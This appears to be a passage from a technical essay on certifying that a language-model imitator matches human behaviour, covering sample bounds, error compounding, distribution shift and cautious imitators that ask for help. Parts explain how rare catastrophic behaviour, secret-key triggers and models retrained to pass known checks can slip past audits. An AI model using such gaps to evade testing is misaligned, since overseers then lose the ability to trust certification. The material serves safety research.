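Ten seconds is optimistic, because the average beginning is 500 tokens long and takes more than a minute to read.

Both bounds leave out a constant factor. The upper bound also leaves out factors of log²(1/ε) and log(1/δ), which at 95% confidence would multiply the first row by about 16 and the last by about 570. Both bounds are for estimating the TV distance to within ε. To pass models at distance ε/2 and reject those at ε, the tester needs an estimate within ε/4, which takes 16 times as many queries.

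The two bounds differ by a factor of 3,000. At ε = 0.1, a certificate could be an ordinary research project or infeasible, depending on where between the bounds the true number of samples lies, which nobody yet knows. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the gap makes no practical difference, because even the lower bound would require everyone on Earth to answer full-time for more than a year.

The lower bound at ε = 0.1 is about twice the size of the collection of one-word answers in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, and the upper bound is about 6,500 times the size. That collection has only about 100 answers for each beginning, and the method needs 20,000. According to *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024), such data predict less than researchers would like even in ordinary psychology, and researchers usually blame the cost of asking enough people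 in enough contexts.

The assumption of 20 options is also optimistic. K has to count every token that either source might produce, and people may use tokens outside the 20 to which a developer restricts the model. If people could use the whole vocabulary of the Qwen models, the upper bound would be about 7,600 times higher. The true number of options for a person is somewhere between 20 and the full vocabulary, and is hard to measure because the rarest options seldom appear.

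People may also answer prefix queries differently from how they write. Someone writing an email already knows what they want to say, while someone continuing a stranger's email has to guess. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, people did worse at this kind of guessing than GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* reports that the words people supply in such tasks are more concrete, more familiar and more varied than word frequencies in web text would predict. A model could therefore match people's one-word answers and still differ from their writing.

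### How small errors add up over a text

Suppose that, along texts written by a person, the model's next-token distribution differs from the person's by an average TV of t. If the two write side by side, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible, they produce the same text until their first disagreement. The probability that this happens at a given step, averaged over the L steps, is at most t, so the TV between complete texts is at most Lt. Two texts already count as different after the first disagreement, so nothing the model writes afterwards can raise the TV.

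For 1,000 tokens, this bound guarantees a TV of 0.01 only if t is at most 0.00001. Checking one step that precisely, after one beginning, takes about K/t² answers, or 2 × 10^11. The method of Price and colleagues needs that many for the whole certificate, so testing one step at a time doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

Whether errors add up this fast depends on what kind they are. If the model has a one-in-100,000 chance at each step of writing something no person would write, the chance that it does so within 1,000 steps is about 1%. If the model instead chooses between two words with probabilities 0.50001 and 0.49999, where a person would choose each half the time, the TV at each step is the same, but the shifts partly cancel. The TV between complete texts then grows no faster than √L, and after 1,000 steps it is at most about 0.0003. The TV from inhuman acts, which a safety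 case has to exclude, therefore grows much faster than the TV from slight changes in style.

Price and colleagues saw this growth when they compared two engines running the same model. In one run, the estimated TV was 0.541 after 500 tokens and 0.677 after 2,000. Memory limits also affected that run, so the difference between the engines may account for only part of the increase.

A mistake can also lead to more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues describe a result by Ross and Bagnell for an imitator that errs with probability ε per action in the situations its demonstrator reaches. Over an episode of T steps, its expected number of mistakes can be as large as about T²ε, because the first mistake can come at any step and may lead to unfamiliar situations where the imitator gets every later action wrong. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a million, the total can reach an average of one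 mistake per episode.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that an imitator's errors need not grow with length if it is trained with the logarithmic loss, as language models are, and if some available setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make the imitators worse. But the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably much easier to reproduce than people, so training this way may not remove the need to test whether a model matches a human.

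*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that, under the same assumption, gives a certificate without any test. If training chooses the best of M possible models using n human texts, the TV is at most √(2 ln(M/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the texts are. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has about 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 would take about 2 trillion human texts. The developer would also have to assume that one of those settings matches people exactly, which is hard to believe and impossible to prove from any sample.

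Without that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training can pick a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the source is about L times that of the best available model. If the best squared distance is 0.0001 and the texts have 1,000 tokens, training may return a model with a squared distance of about 0.1, ignoring constants. They prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness. Another method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. A developer therefore can't infer from good next-token predictions that whole texts are close to human ones.

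### Is real language easier than the worst case?

The figure of 10^650 comes from a language in which all 20 options are equally likely at every step. Human writing is more predictable than that. For example, almost everyone writes "you" after "I look forward to hearing from", so one can fairly object that this estimate of the samples needed is too high.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers to test this objection. The study used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to score 925 human-written stories from Reddit. The average uncertainty was 2.56 nats per token, about the same as choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, that gives about e^2560, or 10^1112, typical texts. Nearly all the probability for long texts is spread across texts that are about equally likely, so this number can stand in for N.

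√N is 10^556. The objection is correct and lowers the estimate by more than 90 orders of magnitude, but the test is still impossible. The true number may be lower, because the model's score can only overstate the true uncertainty. Even so, for √N to be a million, the whole text would need an uncertainty of about 28 nats instead of 2,560. At the rate Zhong and colleagues measured, a reply with that uncertainty would be about 11 tokens long.

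A test that passes an imperfect model would need even more human samples. The formula of Canonne and colleagues for particular distributions makes that number depend roughly on 10^1112 rather than its square root.

People's choices seem to depend on more than the last few words. If each token depended only on the previous three, a tester with 20 options per step would have just 8,000 beginnings to check. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four language models predicted web text as the models were given more of the preceding text. If only the last few words mattered, the predictions would soon have stopped improving. They kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, or around 2,000 tokens, which is twice the length of the text in the budget.

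Scheibner and colleagues consider another explanation, in which a hidden factor such as the topic influences every word. A reader's predictions would then keep improving simply because the reader became surer of the topic. A tester might exploit such a simple structure. But under this explanation, each character would have to carry less than half a bit of information once the topic was known, while Shannon's classic estimate for English is about one bit. Poetry was an exception, since predictions for it seemed to level off.

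The objection is stronger against the bounds for prefix queries. The lower bound relies on the source that nearly always outputs a "stay" token, which is very unlike ordinary prose. A tester comparing two ordinary writers might need far fewer queries than this worst case requires.

But the odd source resembles the model that a safety case has to rule out, one that behaves normally in almost every conversation and very occasionally does something terrible. A developer could use far fewer queries by assuming that the model isn't like that, but the certificate would then depend on what it was supposed to establish. With real language, a large difference in style might take fewer samples to measure, but that is no reason to expect that a rare and dangerous difference will be easy to find.

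### When every answer comes from a different person

A tester who asks each person only once avoids the problem of people remembering their earlier answers. Whether the usual sample sizes still apply depends on how the tester chooses the people.

Suppose a million replies are possible, the model gives each equally often, and the tester wants to compare it with the average of 500,000 particular people. In one possible group, each person always gives the same reply, and no one else gives it. In another, each person picks with equal probability between two replies that no one else gives. If the tester asks each person once, either group produces 500,000 different replies. But the model matches the second group's average exactly and is at a TV distance of ½ from the first group's.

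*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to prove that, with one answer per person, the number of people needed grows in proportion to N. With a million possible replies, 500,000 people aren't enough to detect even a distance of ¼. An ordinary identity test would need about 16,000 answers to detect that distance, ignoring constants.

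A second answer from each person solves the problem. People in the first group always give the same answer twice, while people in the second do so half the time. Garg and colleagues prove that two answers each from about √N/ε² + 1/ε⁴ people are enough for identity testing. When the model is also unknown, three answers each from about N^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) people are enough, plus as many from the model. The tester must also record who gave which answer, because without that record even a number of people proportional to N can be too few.

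None of this is necessary if the certificate covers a large population and the tester recruits people from it at random. Each answer is then an independent draw from the population's overall distribution, and the usual sample sizes apply. For a fixed group, such as one company's clerks, the tester can pick a clerk at random for each question, so that some answer several times and others never. Garg and colleagues also note that the ordinary tests still work if everyone's distribution is nearly the same. But with 100,000 people and a 1% extra chance of error, their simple argument requires each person's distribution to be within 0.0000001 of the average, and real people differ by more than that.

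Volunteers on a survey website are rarely a random sample of the people a model will replace. A certificate based on their answers applies to people like them, so a bank that wanted to certify a model of its own clerks would have to pay those clerks to answer.

Averaging over people also changes what a perfect match means. If one clerk in a thousand is a fraudster, a model that matches the average exactly will act fraudulently in one conversation in a thousand. A bank can dismiss the dishonest clerk, but the model may behave this way wherever the bank uses it. These frauds count towards h, so a model that commits them at this rate could be certified even at ε = 0.

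### Situations the test didn't cover

A certificate applies to the mix of situations in which the tester compared the model with people. Srivastava gives two examples of how that mix can mislead. A benchmark may contain very few abusive messages, while some users mostly send abusive messages. A self-driving car may pass tests in which it rarely snows and then be used by someone who lives where it snows all winter.

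Suppose a model matches the bank's clerks except on emails in a certain dialect, where it always pays the sender, which no clerk would do. If one test email in 100,000 is in this dialect, the average TV over the test emails is 0.00001, so a certificate at ε = 0.01 would be true. If the bank opens a branch where a fifth of customers write in this dialect, the average TV there is 0.2.

Testing on more emails from the same mix improves the prediction only very slowly. With 10,000 test emails, there is a 90% chance that none is in the dialect, and the dangerous model then looks exactly like a safe one. Srivastava proves that any method of predicting the rate of harm from such tests will be wrong by an average of at least 4.5 percentage points for at least one of the two models.

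A tester who can write new emails might do better by guessing which situations are dangerous. But if the dangerous situations follow no pattern the tester can guess, each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding one, and 10,000 attempts succeed at most 10% of the time. Someone could also hide a trigger on purpose. Srivastava shows, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that a person with a secret key could set off behaviour that no tester with realistic computing power could detect without the key.

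A developer can allow for limited changes in the mix of situations. If no situation is more than c times as common in use as it was in the test, the average TV in use is at most cε. To allow for a tenfold increase, the developer has to certify at a tenth of the original ε, which takes about a hundred times as many prefix queries. No value of c covers a situation that never came up in the test, and attackers look for such situations.

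The model's own actions can also change the situations it faces. If it pays one fraudster, others may start writing to it. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier theory on imitation assumed that the world restarts after each episode. Their counterexample is a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could cover everything clients might need. A tester who samples separate conversations of 1,000 tokens makes the same assumption, so the certificate covers a year of dealings with one client only if the tester has sampled whole years of such dealings.

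## Guarantees that claim less and cost less

Certifying a bound on TV takes so many human answers because the bound covers every event, including those nobody has thought of. A developer who promises less can collect far fewer.

### Checking a fixed list of events

Suppose a tester writes down M events before collecting any human answers, such as "the reply contains an account number" or "the reply agrees to pay without asking for an invoice". For each event, the tester needs a program that decides whether a reply belongs to it. If the tester already knows how often the model produces each event, they only need to estimate the human rates.

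The calculation is the same as for learning a whole distribution, but with M events instead of all 2^N sets of outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every observed frequency is within ε of the true human rate if the number of human answers is

m = ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²).

For a million events, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 87,500 human answers. A single event would take about 18,400, so a million events require less than five times as many answers as one. The number of possible outputs doesn't affect the result. At an hour per 1,000-token answer, writing the answers would take 44 years of full-time work. The prefix-query method would take up to 280,000 years at the same ε.

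Here ε is the precision of the estimates, and the certified gap is wider than ε. A perfect model's rates may differ from the observed human frequencies by up to 0.01 by chance, so a developer can count on certifying only a gap of 0.02. To be sure of certifying a gap of 0.01, the developer needs four times as many answers.

At ε = 0.000001 the formula gives almost nine trillion answers, but for the worst harms the tester may not need any human answers. If the model causes a harm in fewer than one conversation in a million, its rate can't be more than one in a million above the human rate, whatever the human rate is. By the 3/ε formula, about three million model conversations without the harm are enough to show this. The tester needs human answers only for events that the model produces more often than ε, to find out whether people do the same.

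The developer gives up protection against differences in any event that isn't on the list. A model that pays one of two invoices when the clerk pays both or neither will pass a check on each invoice separately, but will fail if someone thought to add "pays exactly one" to the list. Listing every possible event would catch every difference, but it would take as many answers as learning the whole distribution.

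### Tests with limited power

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies guarantees of this kind for programs that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. A test receives a patient's file and either the real outcome or one drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a chosen set, the probability that the test outputs "yes" differs by at most ε between the two cases.

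The tests may see only patients' files and outcomes, see the predictions as well, query the predictor about other patients, or read its code. Dwork and colleagues show that, if a certain counting problem is as hard as they assume, a predictor may have to be far more complex to withstand tests that can query it. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a risk-prediction program, because tests that use only its past predictions are much weaker. The same reasoning favours giving an imitator's auditors access to the model as well as a file of its past replies.

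They also give a method for building such a predictor. It starts by predicting ½ for everyone. Each round, it looks for a test in the set that detects a difference larger than ε and shifts the predictions in the direction the test indicates, until no such test remains. Each shift reduces the mean squared error by at least 3ε²/4. The error starts at no more than ¼, so the method stops within 1/(3ε²) rounds, or about 3,300 at ε = 0.01.

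The resulting predictor need not be close to the truth. Suppose half of all payment requests carry a valid authorisation code and the rest carry a forged one. The clerk has the secret key, so he pays the valid requests and refuses the others. The model ignores the codes and pays each request with probability ½. If the codes are cryptographically sound, no test with realistic computing power can tell the model from the clerk without the key. Yet the TV distance between their decisions is ½ on every request, and the model pays about half of the forged ones.

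Ordinary training can, in theory, produce this kind of guarantee without anyone listing the tests. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that look at the k tokens following a prefix drawn from the training distribution. They prove that if a test of limited size can tell the model's continuations from real ones with advantage a, correcting the model with that test would reduce its average loss per token by at least a²/(4k). So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, no such test exists.

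For k = 100 and an advantage of ε = 0.1, the reduction is only 0.000025 per token. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which ordinary training may not do. The formula for the size of the network in the proof is reasonable, but the network's running time includes a factor of (k2^k)^(k/ε²), ignoring a constant in the exponent, which is more than 10^300,000 for these values. The theorem is better evidence about why next-token training works than about any particular model.

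### Training a model to pass the checks

The sample-size formula still holds if the developer chooses the model after seeing the human answers, provided the tester had already fixed the events. The observed frequencies are accurate for all M events at once, so any model can be compared with them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that if a sample is large enough for a whole class of questions, an analyst can choose among those questions in any way.

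But a pass then implies very little about events that aren't on the list. Consider a program that stores the 87,500 human answers and replies with one of them at random. Its rate for every listed event equals the observed frequency, so it passes all million checks, and each rate really is within 0.01 of the human rate. But people almost never write the same 1,000-token text twice, so the program's TV distance from the human distribution is nearly 1.

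Something similar can happen with a more realistic model. Suppose it has 20 faults and the list catches ten. Those ten failures are a sign that there are probably more. If the developer then retrains the model until those ten faults disappear, it will get a perfect score even though the other ten may all remain.

A tester can guard against this by keeping the checks secret. If the tester draws 300 checks at random from a large pool after the developer has finished the model, and the model passes them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the checks in the pool. Once the developer has used those results to retrain the model, the tester needs to draw new checks.

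The formula does not hold when the events depend on the collected human answers. For the program with stored answers, a tester might measure how often people give a reply that the program can also give. The rate is 100% among the collected answers and close to zero among new ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that standard statistical theory assumes a procedure chosen before the data arrive, whereas researchers usually choose new analyses after seeing earlier results.

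One remedy is to reveal as little as possible. If the tester announces only "pass" or "fail", k verdicts can form at most 2^k different sequences, and multiplying M by 2^k covers every list of events that might follow from them. Twenty verdicts raise the number of answers from 87,500 to about 157,000. Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which checks whether a result on the developer's own data agrees with the held-back data. If the two agree, it confirms this without giving a number. Otherwise, it returns a deliberately noisy value. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-back sample, as long as there aren't too many disagreements.

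### Comparing entropies

Another way to ask for less is to compare a summary of each distribution. Entropy, H(P) = Σ P(x) ln(1/P(x)), measures how unpredictable a source is. Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Equivalence Testing*, study a tester that must accept if two unknown distributions are equal and reject if their entropies differ by at least ε. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

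min(N^(3/4)/ε, N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)) + (ln N)²/ε²

samples, and no tester can do much better. If the tester knows one of the distributions, the first part falls to √N/ε. For a million outcomes, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithmic factors:

| ε | Entropy, one known | TV, one known | Entropy, both unknown | TV, both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29,000 | 100,000 | 230,000 | 215,000 |
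| 0.01 | 2 million | 10 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 190 million | 1 billion | 220 million | 1 billion |

An entropy gap of 0.01 and a TV of 0.01 aren't equally large differences, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, the reduction in samples is modest, and for long texts √N is still too many samples to collect.

Equal entropy also doesn't mean that the same replies are likely. The clerk asks for the invoice 60% of the time and pays at once 1% of the time. A model that swaps those two rates has the same entropy, but its TV from the clerk is 0.59. If the clerk always refuses and the model always pays, both entropies are zero and the TV is 1. As with kernel discrepancies, a large entropy gap proves that two distributions differ, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close.

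The algorithm of Canonne and colleagues would probably detect the swap anyway, because it first tests for a large Hellinger distance, but its stated guarantee covers only entropy. Canonne and colleagues show that an entropy gap can come only from a large Hellinger distance or from a second term, which the algorithm checks separately.

### Using entropy to test structured distributions

Entropy is more useful when the tester can assume each part of an output depends on only a few others. A Bayesian network models such an output as L yes-or-no variables, each depending directly on at most d others. Canonne and colleagues give a closeness test for two such networks. The test rejects when the TV is at least ε, and the tester needn't know which variables depend on which.

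The test takes every group of d + 1 variables and compares the two sources' entropies on that group. If all of these match closely enough, the networks must have nearly the same pattern of dependence. Any large TV must then show up within some small group, where a Hellinger test can find it. Up to logarithmic factors, the test needs

min(2^(3d/4) L/ε², 2^(2d/3) L^(4/3)/ε^(8/3)) + L²/ε⁴

samples. Learning both networks takes about 2^d L/ε². For L = 100 and ε = 0.1:

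| d | Samples to test | Samples to learn | Groups to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 million | 80,000 | 3.9 million |
| 20 | 430 million | 10 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

When there are few dependencies, learning takes far fewer samples, but the computing time of the known methods grows exponentially with L. When there are many, testing saves samples but requires checking too many groups.

Suppose that each token in a text has 20 options and depends only on the previous three tokens. Five yes-or-no variables can encode a token, so 1,000 tokens make L = 5,000, and d is at most 19. At ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 260 billion complete human texts, compared with 10^650 without the assumption. But Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions of English were still improving at about 2,000 tokens of context, so a certificate that assumed a three-token memory would apply to a much simpler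 writer than any real person.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

A developer can also build the caution into the imitator and let it ask for human answers only when it needs them. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues starts with a list of possible models of the human and a prior weight for each. Whenever the human acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the action well gain weight. It then follows these steps:

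1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. Use the probability left over to ask the human to choose.

Suppose the imitator has kept two models of the clerk, which match the "clerk" and "model" columns of the table in the first section. The lower of their two probabilities is 0.55 for asking for the invoice, 0.25 for passing the email on, 0.14 for refusing and 0.01 for paying at once. These add up to 0.95, so the imitator asks the clerk the other 5% of the time. With two models, the chance of asking the clerk equals the TV between them. If a third plausible model never paid at once, the imitator would never pay at once on its own.

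As long as the true human policy is among the kept models, the imitator is never more likely than the human to take any given action without asking. Including the times it asks, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the human, where θ is the chance of asking. This limits the ratio between the two probabilities, which a TV bound can't do. These factors multiply over many steps, so the imitator also has to ask less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so the questions become rarer but may never stop.

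Let w be the prior weight of the true policy. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true policy is at most α/w, so α should be far below w. Suppose that a bad event has probability p over t steps when the human acts throughout. If the world treats the imitator's actions and the human's alike, the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays among the kept models is at most

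t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³,

where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³ and A is the number of possible actions. The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms.

The toy experiment used the travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. Each of the three clients had four preferences, and each preference could take one of three probabilities, which makes 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quit if the recommendations clearly came from the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10^(−14), the imitator consulted the agent an average of 487 times and no client quit. Clients made requests in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator consulted the agent on about 4% of requests.

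The theorem explains very little of this success. With equal starting weights, s is about 2 × 10^50, and the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability with the human acting is less than about 10^(−2.7 × 10^19). The result that the true policy stays among the kept models is much stronger, since the chance that the true policy is dropped in this experiment was at most about one in 190 million.

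### How many questions would a real imitator need?

The theorems assume that the true human policy is on the imitator's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. They hope that a good approximation would be enough, but leave that case unresolved. Even if the true policy is on the list, its prior weight may be tiny.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in the replies to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post in which Cohen presented the imitator. Suppose N models are equally plausible and only one is right. Each wrong model predicts the human perfectly except at one decision, different for each model, where its error would be catastrophic. The imitator has to ask the human at each of those decisions, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano suggested that w could be below 2^(−10^14).

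Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it far-fetched. He expected most wrong models to fail early and in the same places, so each human answer would rule out many of them. The dispute is therefore about models that predict well until an error would do the most damage. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a method for a simplified case. The number of questions it needs depends mainly on the total weight of such models divided by the weight of the true one. Christiano thought this ratio might be 2^100 or more, which would mean about 10^30 questions.

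Later work changes when the learner asks for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner asks a mentor unless the situation is close to one it has already asked about. It avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, but the theorem again assumes that the mentor's policy is in a known class. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that a capable mentor may be too expensive and lets the learner abstain instead. An imitator of the clerk could leave a strange email unanswered, but abstaining doesn't help in a job where doing nothing is dangerous.

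### Replacing the exact calculation with a neural network

No computer can update a weight for every plausible model of a person. Training a neural network usually produces one set of parameters, which Christiano compares to finding the single most probable model. The rule for asking depends on differences between models' predictions, so it can't be used with only one model.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn to make Bayesian predictions. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to infer the unknown quantities in several common statistical models. The results were about as good as those of standard methods. But according to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), in earlier experiments transformers departed from the Bayesian rule outside the kinds of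 problem they trained on, and language models violated a condition that, in certain settings, every Bayesian predictor must meet. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) says that nobody knows the correct Bayesian answer for natural language, so researchers can't check a language model against it.

Even perfect Bayesian predictions wouldn't be enough. Suppose two models of the clerk are equally plausible, and one never pays at once while the other does so 2% of the time. The Bayesian prediction is their average, 1%, so a network that had learned it perfectly would pay at once in one email out of a hundred. The cautious imitator would never do so without asking, but it needs the separate models and their weights, which can't be recovered from the average.

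A developer could train several networks and ask the human whenever they disagree. This is a sensible precaution, and Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which an imitator that did this was more robust. But the guarantee depends on one of the kept models being right, and networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. If five networks all mistakenly assign probability 1 to paying any sender who writes in a certain dialect, the lowest of the five probabilities is 1, so the imitator pays without asking.
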